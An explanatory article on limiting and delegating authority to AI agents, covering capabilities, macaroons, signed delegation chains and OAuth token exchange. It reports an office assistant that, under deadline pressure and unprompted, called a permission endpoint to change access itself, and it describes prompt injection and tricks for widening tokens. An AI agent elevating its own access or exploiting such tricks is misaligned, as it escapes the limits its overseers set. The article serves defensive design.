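# Delegated scope for AI agents: setting permissions at creation and preventing agents from widening them

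## What it means to give an agent limited authority

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by operating other software. It reads files, queries databases, sends messages, and makes bookings and payments. To do these things for someone, it needs access that the person or their employer already has, and security engineers call handing over this access delegation. The question of how much access to delegate arose in the 1960s, when several people first shared one computer. By the 1970s it had led to the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Agents make this principle harder to apply because, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user usually states a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information. Two routes to the same goal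 may need different permissions, and nobody knows at the start which route the agent will take.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes his team's test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, instead of filing a request, the agent called the permission endpoint, the address used to change who can see what. It did this without being told to or attacked. Vuppala does not state whether the call went through, and a single anecdote can't establish how often agents do this.

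Vuppala then works through the case of a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks the assistant for view access to a dashboard. Her sign-in and request establish who is asking and what she wants, but not what the agent may do on her behalf. The quick solution is to let the agent use a shared administrator account, but then every call succeeds and the log shows only the account's name. In Vuppala's design, Emily sees exactly what the agent will submit and confirms it. The system then records the agent, her account, the dashboard, and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for view access. The record expires if the agent does not use it. When the agent calls the permission endpoint anyway, the application identifies the caller as the assistant and refuses. Once an approver has signed off, a separate service makes the change using a credential the agent never sees.

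### The terms, on a running example

In a second case, a company's bookkeeper sets up a finance assistant that may read the company's invoices and pay its suppliers, up to 500 euros in total, until Friday. The assistant hands the invoices of one supplier, a cleaning firm, to a second agent, which may pay that firm up to 200 euros until Wednesday.

The company, the bookkeeper and both agents are *principals*, meaning persons, organisations or programs whose authority someone can grant, limit and check. In the 1960s, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, writing about shared computers at MIT, used the word for whoever paid for the machine time. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), used it for the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore accountable. The accountability part fits agents badly. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated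 Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for an industry body called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that an agent that exists for a few seconds cannot answer for anything. The responsible party has to be whoever set the task, or perhaps whoever supplied the model or the tools. The finance assistant is therefore a principal in the sense that it can be given limited authority, but people are to blame for what it does.

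A *permission* is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading a particular invoice. A *scope* is the bounded set of permissions and conditions that an agent gets for a task. In the example, it covers the invoices, the suppliers, the 500 euros and the Friday deadline. A *credential*, or token, is signed or secret data that the agent carries as evidence of its scope and that a service accepts. The *enforcement point* is the component outside the agent that allows or refuses each action. In the example, it is at the payment service.

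*Attenuation* means passing on a scope no wider than one's own. It helps to think of a scope as the set of requests it lets through. Call the assistant's scope S and the second agent's scope T. Attenuation requires T ⊆ S: whatever T lets through, S must let through as well. The second agent's grant passes, since the cleaning firm is one of the suppliers, 200 is less than 500, and Wednesday comes before Friday. A grant of 50 euros until Saturday would fail despite the smaller sum, because S lets nothing through on Saturday. (The words "in total" strain this picture. Whether a payment of 300 euros fits under the limit depends on what the assistant has already paid, which nobody can read off the request alone.)

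To *mint* a credential is to create a new one with a stated scope, and mint time is the moment of creation. People who work with OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act on an account at another, say "issue" instead. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Agent Trust Kits*, which documents an experimental software library, distinguishes the two words by where the credential comes from. Under OAuth, a client asks an authorisation server for a token, which typically lasts a session or longer. A program mints a capability token itself, on the spot, after a policy check passes. That token covers one action and typically expires in 30 to 120 seconds. The manual of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, uses "mint" for deriving a credential with some of the original's rights and never more.

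The choice of word matters less than who creates the credential. A central issuer can compare the new scope with the old one before issuing it. If a holder can create credentials without asking anyone, something else has to prevent it from making a copy with wider scope. On a single machine, the kernel does this by keeping the credentials itself and letting programs hold only references to them. Between machines that don't share a kernel, cryptography has to prevent wider copies.

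### Permission and authority

*Authority* is everything a principal can bring about, directly through its permissions or indirectly through others that act for it. Suppose an agent has no permission to delete a certain file but may send messages to a clean-up program, which deletes any file described as obsolete in a message. The agent can then get the file deleted by describing it as obsolete. This breaks no rule, because the agent has permission to send the message and the program has permission to delete the file.

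This form of the distinction between permission and authority comes from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*. In their example, Alice may read a system's password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on both permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and behaviour (Alice passes the text on). An auditor who looks only at the permissions can reliably rule out Bob's authority if no chain of permitted contacts links him to the file. If there is such a chain, Bob might have authority, and the auditor can only find out more by learning how the programs along the chain behave.

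Not everyone uses "permission" and "authority" this way. In *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about capabilities, Nicol (2026) took permission to be what a policy allows and authority to be what the machinery lets happen. The computer scientist Alan Karp objected that his own distinction was different. He gave the example of a web server, where anyone who visits a home page sees its contents, although only the server and the administrator have permission to read the file that holds it. An analysis of permissions alone would wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp added that a principal's authority changes when the program it calls starts to behave differently, even though the principal's permission stays the same. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed formal definitions of both terms, since those in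 Miller's thesis were informal.

Karp's remark matters in practice for agents because their tools change often. Suppose the finance assistant is allowed to send notes to the program that stores suppliers' bank details. If an update makes that program act on the notes automatically, the assistant can redirect every payment the company makes to its suppliers, even though its credential hasn't changed.

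This distinction also makes least privilege ambiguous, because Miller and Shapiro note that it could mean least permission or least authority. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. Since those names could refer to any of the user's files, the program must be able to reach every file the user can reach. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes only those to `cat`. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority but doesn't need it, so a stricter system could remove the excess without breaking anything. Much of the design of agent credentials involves changing tasks that need all of the user's access, as `cp` does, into tasks that need access only to specific resources, as `cat` does.

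### The confused deputy and capabilities

Giving a program more authority than it needs can cause harm even if the program is not malicious and has no ordinary bugs. The standard example is a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because of the compiler's permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

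Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each. The compiler could refuse names in the system directory, but some users have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. The output code was correct until the compiler received its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. A program in this position is a *confused deputy*, which someone who lacks its permissions leads to use them on their behalf. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

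The remedy he favours is the *capability*. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of such machines, traces the word to Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, published in 1966 and issued as an MIT report in 1965. In their design, every running computation has a list of capabilities, each of which points to one object and specifies the actions allowed on it. A computation can reach nothing outside its list. It can start a subordinate computation and grant it entries from the list, optionally with reduced rights (such as permission to run a piece of code but not to read it), but it cannot grant a capability that its own list does not imply.

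Because a capability both identifies an object and authorises its use, the compiler can no longer confuse its own authority with the user's. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

That cure works only while the same credential both identifies a resource and authorises its use. Bucci and colleagues warn that a credential covering many resources separates these functions again, since the holder must specify the resource in each request. The finance assistant's scope has this weakness because its credential covers payments to suppliers, but the account number for each payment comes from whoever sent the invoice. A forged invoice achieves little if "supplier" in the scope means a fixed list of accounts, but if it means whoever the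 assistant takes to be a supplier, the forger can use the assistant's authority to get paid.

*Prompt injection* occurs when an agent reads text and follows it as though it were an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on content that has none. This is hard to avoid with an inbox, for example, because the agent needs permission to read messages that strangers can send.

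### Two rules for passing authority on

The first rule is that nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. Dennis and Van Horn built this rule into an instruction, and the condition T ⊆ S expresses it for a single grant. The rule also applies to a *delegation chain*, the sequence of grants from the first principal to the agent that acts. If each scope lies inside the one before it, the last lies inside the first, however long the chain is.

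The second rule is that a service should accept only authority whose origin can be shown. A token for 200 euros is narrow, but it confers no authority if the agent that minted it had no budget. Bucci and colleagues would have the service require proof that the particular request is authorised, whereas most systems identify the caller and look up what that identity may do. In the running example, the company is the *root of authority* because the payment service keeps its account and already trusts it. The second agent must show a grant from the assistant, along with the company's grant to the assistant. The resource owner must trust the component that checks the proof.

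Both rules govern credentials, so they limit permissions more tightly than authority. Neither rule stops the assistant from making a payment because the second agent asked for it. Bucci and colleagues conclude from this that forbidding an agent to delegate at all tends to backfire, because the agent can share its secret or relay requests, and the record then no longer shows who originated them. In the example, relaying could raise the amount the second agent can spend from 200 euros to the assistant's 500, but no further, provided that the assistant has no other source of money.

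### Instructions and constraints

The bookkeeper could also write "never spend more than 500 euros" in the assistant's prompt. The model would then process that sentence along with the invoices, the e-mails and the results of earlier steps, all of which influence its output. The instruction makes overspending less likely, by an amount that depends on the model and on what else it reads, but even a small failure rate adds up over many tasks. If an assistant broke the limit in one task out of a thousand, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one breach in a thousand tasks would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

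A check at the payment service compares the payee, amount and date with the scope, without processing the e-mail that persuaded the assistant to make the payment. In Biometric Update, Vuppala proposes a similar test for the permission endpoint, which should refuse the agent whatever led to the attempt, whether time pressure, a deceptive text or the agent's own conclusion. Such a limit constrains the agent, whereas a limit in the prompt only instructs it. The constraint holds only if the agent cannot rewrite it, which is one reason to keep the permission endpoint out of reach. An agent able to change Emily's access might also be able to change its own. An increase in an agent's own authority without a grant from someone entitled to give it is called *self-elevation*. The check must also cover every route to the money. Surapani and colleagues would place it at each tool call, because a broad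 credential granted at the start would otherwise let everything through.

The bookkeeper still has to decide what to write in the scope. Bucci and colleagues, who favour constraints over prompts, concede that fixed policies are probably inadequate for agents, because the least privilege an agent needs changes as it works out how to do its task. A scope that is too narrow stops the work. Having the agent ask for each missing permission encourages the user to click OK without reading, and eventually to grant broad permissions just to stop the requests. Even a well-chosen scope has limits. The payment service can confirm that 180 euros went to the cleaning firm before Wednesday, but it cannot check whether anyone cleaned the office.

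## Tokens that can be narrowed but not widened

The finance assistant, the second agent and the payment service may run on machines that share no kernel, so each agent holds its token as data that it can copy and edit. In OAuth token exchange, the holder asks the authorisation server for every narrower token. Other designs let the holder narrow a token without asking the server, and the service refuses any token that someone has widened.

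The simplest of these is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in *Macaroons* (2014). They meant it as an improvement on the cookie, the small piece of data a website uses to recognise a logged-in browser.

### A chain of keyed hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. A keyed hash also takes a secret key, and HMAC is the standard way to build one. HMAC(k, m) denotes its output for key k and message m. Without k, nobody can feasibly compute the output for a new message or work out k from other outputs. An output also looks random, so it can serve as the key for another HMAC.

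To mint a macaroon, the payment service picks a secret root key K and a public identifier, and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Whoever wants to add a restriction, which the paper calls a caveat, computes

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ).

The token consists of the identifier, the restrictions in readable text, and only the last of these values. In the running example, the company starts with a token for its whole account, and two narrowings follow:

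```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "company account, token 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "listed suppliers; 500 euros in total; until Friday")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "cleaning firm; 200 euros in total; until Wednesday")
```

The bookkeeper holds s₀, computes s₁ and gives the assistant the identifier, the first restriction and s₁. The assistant computes s₂ and gives the second agent the identifier, both restrictions and s₂. Neither of them contacts the payment service. (Each line bundles three limits, a shortcut that Birgisson and colleagues suggest to save hashing.)

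When the second agent asks to pay 180 euros on Tuesday, it sends its token with the request. The service finds K from the identifier, recomputes the three values and compares the last with the one in the token. If they match, it checks the request against every restriction. The service has to keep the running total itself.

To get the assistant's wider scope, the second agent would have to delete the second restriction and present s₁. But it has only s₂, which was computed with s₁ as the key, and an HMAC's output does not reveal its key. Nor can the agent compute s₁ itself, because that requires s₀ or K, and it has neither. Changing "200" to "2000" in the text also fails, because the service then computes a final value different from s₂.

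The agent can add a restriction that reads "2000 euros in total; until Friday", and the service will accept the token, but the agent gains no permissions because all the restrictions must hold at once. If Rᵢ is the set of requests that satisfy restriction i, the token's scope is R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, and intersecting that with another set cannot add a request. So T ⊆ S holds whatever the new restriction is, and the service never has to compare two scopes.

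All this depends on HMAC being as strong as cryptographers believe. López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) formalizes the argument. According to Birgisson and colleagues, her proofs cover three constructions and showed that restrictions involving a third party need encryption that also detects tampering.

A restriction can require evidence from someone other than the holder. The bookkeeper could require a fraud-checking company to approve each payment. The second agent would then fetch an approval and send it with the request. The approval is itself a small macaroon and may last only seconds. The restriction contains the approval's key in two encrypted copies, one for the fraud checker and one that the payment service can open after recomputing the chain up to that point, so the payment service needs no arrangement with the fraud checker. Before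 sending the approval, the agent's software ties it to the main token by hashing their final values together, so a dishonest service that receives it can't use it elsewhere.

### Where macaroons fall short for agents

Verifying a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can create a macaroon with any scope, so only the service that minted the macaroon can safely verify it. For example, the cleaning firm could not verify that an agent is authorized to pay unless the payment service gave the firm its root key, which would also let the firm forge payment authorizations.

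A plain macaroon is also a *bearer* credential, which works for whoever has a copy. This is a particular weakness for agents, because their tokens can end up in model inputs, tool outputs and messages between agents, where other programs may read them. A *holder-bound* credential addresses this by working only with proof that the sender has a particular private key. Birgisson and colleagues show how to bind a macaroon to its holder by adding a restriction that every request must come with a message signed by that key. Madden (2024), in slides on using macaroons with OAuth, lists key binding and expiry among the standard OAuth fields that can serve as restrictions. His main reasons not to use macaroons are that no standard defines them and that few people like the most widely used library.

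Because these tokens start with full access and are narrowed by restrictions, a service can accidentally widen them by adding an operation, even though their holders cannot. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that offers only reading and later adds a delete operation. Older tokens may have no restriction on operations, since nobody needed one, and they would now allow deletion. Similarly, if the payment service began to let customers edit suppliers' bank details, the assistant's limits on payee, amount and date might not stop the assistant from editing them. To prevent this, the service can refuse new operations to old tokens, or the minter can restrict a token to one version of the service.

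### Chains of signatures

Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret. A signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot sign with it. In the running example, the company signs token A, which gives the holder of the assistant's key a scope of 500 euros until Friday. The assistant then signs token B, which gives the holder of the second agent's key a scope of 200 euros for the cleaning firm until Wednesday. The second agent presents both tokens and signs its request. The payment service needs to know only the company's public key in advance, because token A contains the assistant's public key and token B contains the second agent's.

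Birgisson and colleagues sketched this form but thought it too slow for wide use. On their 2.33 GHz server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds. Signing with RSA, an older signature method, took 458 microseconds, and making a new key pair took 54,000, so one processor core could make at most 18 pairs a second. A complete check of a macaroon with four restrictions added 470 microseconds to a web request on a local network.

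Speed is no longer much of an objection. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) used a newer signature method, Ed25519, and measured a median of 151.4 microseconds for a three-level delegation chain over 10,000 runs. The two sets of figures come from different machines and can't be compared directly, but both times are negligible beside the time a language model takes to choose an action. Size may be a bigger problem. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) puts a single token at 1 to 4 kilobytes and warns that a chain of two or more will often exceed web servers' size limits for request headers.

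Biscuit is a token format that adds public-key signatures to the macaroon idea. Its rules are written in a variant of Datalog, a language for logical deduction, so every service that checks a Biscuit token must be able to evaluate them. Niyikiza prefers a fixed list of restriction types that a service can compare by their structure. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) also avoids Biscuit and bases its data format on the signed tokens that OAuth systems already use.

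Niyikiza and Asor have submitted their designs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but neither design is a standard. Anyone can submit a draft, which lapses after at most six months unless renewed, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress. In June 2026, the IETF's document tracker listed Niyikiza's draft as an individual document outside all of its publication streams. Asor's draft, from September, is also an individual one, and Asor hopes to merge the two approaches. A service that adopted either design today might have to change its tokens later.

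Unlike in macaroons, token B in these chains states its scope afresh, so the assistant can write a larger number there and still produce a valid signature. The signature shows only that the assistant wrote the token. The service enforces the limit by comparing token B with token A and refusing B if it is wider.

### The check and a refusal

The two drafts and AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, arrange the check differently. The following procedure combines them. The service refuses the request as soon as a step fails.

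1. Verify the first token's signature with a public key that the service already trusts (here, the company's).
2. Verify each later token's signature with the key named in the token before it.
3. Check that each token's scope lies inside the scope of the token before it.
4. Check that no token has expired, and that none expires later than the token before it.
5. Check that the chain is no longer than the first token allows, and that no holder has raised this limit.
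6. Check that nobody has revoked any of the tokens.
7. Check that the sender has signed this request with the private key that belongs to the last token.
8. Check that the request lies inside the last token's scope.

Suppose the cleaning firm's invoice comes to 600 euros, and the assistant signs token B, which lets the second agent pay up to 600 euros until Wednesday. The company's signature on token A and the assistant's on token B are both valid, but the service refuses the payment because token B's limit exceeds the 500 euros allowed by token A. It would refuse even a payment of 50 euros, since an invalid chain confers no authority. With a macaroon, the assistant could add the restriction "600 euros in total", and a payment of 50 euros would still go through because the 500-euro limit would remain in force.

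Leaving the limit out of token B does not bypass the check. Asor's rules require every limit in the parent token to reappear in the child, because a missing limit would mean an unlimited amount.

A second agent might instead try to pair its 600-euro token with a wider parent, such as a 1,000-euro token that the company had given the assistant for a different job. The signature on the 600-euro token would pass with either parent, because both name the assistant's key. Both drafts prevent this swap by storing in each child token a hash of its parent. The 1,000-euro token has a different hash, so the service refuses the chain.

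The designs differ most in how they handle revocation. Niyikiza deliberately left it out of the March version of his draft and relied on short lifetimes, so that the service could check a chain without contacting anyone. Asor has the service consult a stored list of revoked tokens, and concedes that the service may accept a revoked token until it fetches the new list. AgentCap checks every link in the chain for revocation each time. A macaroon service that keeps its root keys in a database can delete K, which cancels the company's token and every token derived from it.

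The proof of the holder's key also needs more care with payments than with reading a file. Someone who intercepts a signed request could send it again unchanged. Niyikiza recommends that the service accept a proof only within about 30 seconds of its creation, but a duplicate payment can easily arrive in that time. So although the service can check the chain from the tokens alone, for irreversible actions such as payments it must also record which proofs it has already accepted.

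### How well the check works in tests

In two controlled scenarios, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao made nine attempts to enlarge authority delegated under AgentCap or to reuse it in an unrelated session, and AgentCap blocked all nine. This is evidence that AgentCap enforces its rules, at least against attempts its builders thought of, but it does not show how often agents would make such attempts on their own.

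The two researchers also tested each model with and without AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks that include hostile text meant to redirect an agent. The percentages below give the result without AgentCap first.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
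| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0.0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0.0 | 73.0 → 65.4 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of narrowing tokens. AgentCap also checks the purpose the model declares for each call, the steps it has already completed, and whether a sensitive argument such as a payee came from a trusted source, and any of these checks may account for much of the gain. The results come from single runs, and even zero successes in 949 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3 per cent. AgentCap faced the same attacks as the unprotected agents, so the results don't show how it would do against an attacker who had studied its policy.

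The policies also had an advantage that an ordinary deployment would lack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote them by hand and froze them before the runs, which is good practice, but for InjecAgent they used a list that matched each user task to its legitimate tool. They found that some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o involved arguments the policy did not protect or fields it had not marked as untrusted. Others targeted only the text of the agent's answer, and no check on tool calls could have stopped those.

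### Deciding whether one scope lies inside another

Comparing scopes is trivial when they contain only amounts and dates. It is harder when a scope describes files, web addresses or conditions, because the service must check whether every request that satisfies the child's rule also satisfies the parent's. There may be infinitely many possible requests, so the service can't test them all and has to compare the rules themselves. For some rule languages, no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

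A service can misjudge even a simple rule if it treats the rule as plain text. Suppose token A lets an agent read anything in the folder `/invoices`, and its child, token B, names `/invoices/../payroll`. A program that compares only the opening characters finds `/invoices` in both and accepts token B. But on most computers `..` means "go up one folder", so the file system opens `/payroll`. Niyikiza's remedy is to resolve such steps before comparing the paths, both when checking the chain of tokens and when checking the request.

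Network addresses raise the same problem because one address can be written in several ways, and programs can read the same spelling differently. A program that ignores leading zeros reads `010.0.0.1` as 10.0.0.1, while one that follows an old convention reads the leading zero as a sign of base eight and gets 8.0.0.1. If the parent allows only addresses that begin with 10, the first program treats the child as inside its parent's scope and the second treats it as outside. The disagreement is more dangerous when it is between the service that checks an address and the tool that connects to it, because the service then approves one destination and the agent reaches another.

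Niyikiza's March version, since replaced by a June version, contains an error of this sort in its rules. It defines an asterisk in a file pattern as any run of characters without a slash, so `/data/*` covers the files directly in the data folder but none in its subfolders. But the rule for comparing patterns uses only the text before the asterisk, and the draft gives `/data/reports/*` as a valid narrowing of `/data/*`. The child token can therefore allow access to `/data/reports/q3.pdf`, which the parent does not cover. The service doesn't catch this later because it tests the request against only the last token.

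A service could limit the harm from such mistakes by testing each request against every token in the chain, as in effect happens with a macaroon. Even if the comparison had been wrong, the service would still refuse the file because the parent's pattern doesn't allow it. This takes a little extra work and would not help where the checking service and the tool interpret the same path differently.

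Conditions written as formulas can hide a widening in their grammar. Niyikiza gives the example of a parent that allows `amount < 10000` and a child that rewrites this as

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

The child repeats the parent's condition in full and appears to add to it. But `&&` (and) binds more tightly than `||` (or), so the formula accepts any amount that satisfies either side of the `||`, and the limit grows a hundredfold. Niyikiza therefore requires the child to bracket the parent's condition and each addition separately, and to join them with `&&`. The service checks this by counting brackets, without interpreting the formula.

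His general policy is to refuse a child token whenever the service can't establish by simple rules that it is narrower than its parent. This is cautious, but it also rejects harmless tokens. If a parent forbids the values a and b, a child that forbids a, b and c is narrower, yet the service refuses it because the March rules accept a negated condition only if it is identical to the parent's. The holder must then go back to the original issuer for a new token. Niyikiza writes that this comparison of child and parent is the novel part of the design, and its formal verification was still under way in March.

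AgentCap avoids most of the difficulty by allowing fewer kinds of narrowing. A delegated token must have exactly the same action and resource as its parent. Its lifetime and budget (counted in calls, not euros) can't exceed the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth must be smaller. The service then only has to check that names match and compare numbers. But if "suppliers" and "the cleaning firm" count as two resources, the assistant couldn't use delegation to narrow its scope from all suppliers to the cleaning firm.

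Both drafts limit the length of a chain with a field called `del_max_depth`, but two systems can interpret the same value differently because Niyikiza counts hand-overs and Asor counts tokens. A value of 1 lets the first holder delegate once under Niyikiza's rules and not at all under Asor's. In Asor's steps, the service also compares the length only with the limit in the first token. If the assistant lowers the limit to stop the second agent from delegating further, those steps do not enforce the lower limit.

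### What the agent can still reach

Even a perfect check would establish only that one chain of tokens grants no more than its root allowed. The agent that presents the chain may have other ways to act. If the second agent also has the password to the company's online banking, it can pay 600 euros there even though the payment service refuses the token. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore assume that agents cannot bypass the component through which their tool calls pass.

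The assistant may also give the second agent more, because a child's scope may equal its parent's. A forged message about an urgent bill might lead the assistant to grant that agent the full 500 euros until Friday, and every step of the check would still pass.

Narrowing a token also doesn't cancel the wider one. When Niyikiza presented the June version to the OAuth working group's mailing list, a reader signing as Neil (2026) objected that it lacked a protection that macaroons have. An agent that receives a narrowed macaroon never sees the previous value in the chain, so it can't go back to it. In a chain of signatures, the second agent receives the whole of token A because it must present A along with token B. Neil asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending such a parent token back to an agent nearer the start.

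The payment service prevents misuse by requiring proof of the holder's key. In the June version, Niyikiza has the service accept a token for an action only if the token is last in a verified chain and the sender has its private key. Token A names the assistant's key, so the second agent cannot use a copy of it. This defence fails if the two agents run under one account and can read each other's keys. It also does not cover an agent that obeys someone because they sent it a token, which would make that agent a confused deputy. Asor acknowledges that parent tokens stay valid and recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the tokens that agents act with.

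Both drafts limit the length of a chain but not the number of children. The assistant could give ten agents 500 euros each, and all ten chains would pass the comparison, even though the company meant to allow 500 euros in total.

Niyikiza points out that even strict narrowing can serve an attacker. Suppose a fraudster's account is on the company's list of suppliers, and a deceptive message leads the assistant to issue a token for that one account, limited to 200 euros and one day. Because this token is narrower than its parent in every respect, the payment service would accept it and pay the fraudster.

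## OAuth and the proof of who granted what

A chain of signed tokens has to start from a key that the payment service already trusts. Under OAuth 2.0, many online services accept tokens from a central server instead of checking a chain, and the user never has to give one application the password to another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

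OAuth involves four parties. The user has the account at the airline. The *client* is the program that wants access, in this case the calendar. The *authorisation server* signs the user in, asks for consent and issues the token. The airline's booking system is the service that accepts it. If the finance assistant is the client and the payment service accepts the token, the steps are:

1. The assistant sends the bookkeeper's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants.
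2. The bookkeeper signs in there, so the assistant never sees the password, and approves the list.
3. The server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for a token, directly with the server.
5. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The payment service checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether it covers the request.

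The current revision, OAuth 2.1, also protects the code in step 3. The assistant sends a hash of a fresh secret in step 1 and the secret itself in step 4, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it.

The permissions in step 1 are usually short names such as `invoices:read` or `payments:create`, and OAuth calls the field that holds them `scope`. This is confusing because the list covers only part of the assistant's scope and has no room for the approved suppliers or the 500 euros.

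### Token exchange

Suppose the assistant wants the second agent to pay the cleaning firm. If it lent that agent its own token, the payment service could not tell the two apart. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. To the service, an agent that impersonates the bookkeeper is indistinguishable from the bookkeeper. An agent with delegated rights keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both. The exchange can work as follows:

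1. The assistant sends the authorisation server its own token, which names the bookkeeper as the person it acts for, and another token that identifies the second agent. It also names the service and the permissions it wants.
2. The server verifies both tokens. It then decides, by its own policy, whether the second agent may act for the bookkeeper and with which permissions.
3. The server signs a new token, and the assistant passes it to the second agent.
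4. The second agent presents the new token to the payment service.

Leaving out the issuer, the expiry and the signature, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "aud":   "payment-service",
  "sub":   "bookkeeper",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleaning-payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` (subject) identifies the person the agent acts for. The outer `act` (actor) identifies the agent that is acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. If a payment goes wrong, the company can see from the payment service's log that the bookkeeper's authority passed through the assistant to the second agent.

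But the payment service can't use this record to check that the scope became narrower at each step. The inner entry names the assistant without stating what it was allowed to do, so the service has no earlier scope to compare with the new one. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors are "informational only" under the standard. The service has to base its decision on the top-level fields and the current actor. The assistant has not signed its entry, and only the authorisation server has signed the token, so the service has to rely on that server for an accurate history.

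Narrowing therefore depends on the server comparing the scopes when it issues the token. If the server mistakenly added `payroll:read`, the token would still have a valid signature and a plausible history. The server must also check that the two tokens in step 1 belong together. If it only verified each one separately, someone could combine the bookkeeper's token from one job with an agent's identity token from another, and the server would sign a record of a delegation that nobody had made. The optional `may_act` field in the user's token helps prevent this by naming who may act for the user.

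A central server makes policy easier to manage and tokens easier to revoke, but each hand-over requires a request to the server, which hash-chained tokens avoid. When the agents belong to different companies, it is also harder to say which server is central. Several people have submitted drafts to the IETF to fill the gaps. Prasad and colleagues define six formats for recording the chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the service can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single way to represent who acts for whom, because the existing standards do this inconsistently.

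### Rich Authorization Requests

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard from 2023, deal with the coarseness of permission names. They add a field, `authorization_details`, in which a client can describe what it wants to do. In the IETF's payment example, the client asks to start, check and cancel a transfer of 123.50 euros to a named merchant at a given account. A similar request for the cleaning firm could contain:

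```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "180.00" },
  "creditorName": "Cleaning firm",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "the firm's account number" }
}]
```

If the bookkeeper approves this and the payment service enforces it, a later forged invoice can't redirect the payment. The protection fails if the assistant copied the number from a forged invoice and the bookkeeper didn't notice.

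The example describes one payment of a fixed amount. "Up to 500 euros in total until Friday" would need a different type of request, with a field for the spending limit, and the payment service would have to support that field and track the total spent. The meaning of every field depends on the type, so a server needs the type's rules to determine whether one request is narrower than another.

Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard gives clients no way to look up what a type requires, so the developers of the client and the server have to agree on it separately. This is manageable for an app that always uses the same bank, but harder for an agent that finds a new service during a task. Zehavi proposes that servers publish descriptions of their types and return an error identifying the details a request lacks.

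### Identifying the agent

Even a detailed grant is hard to use well if the service misidentifies the agent as the human user. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the patient's whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record and adds a standard caveat that it did not use all available information. The doctor overlooks the caveat. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

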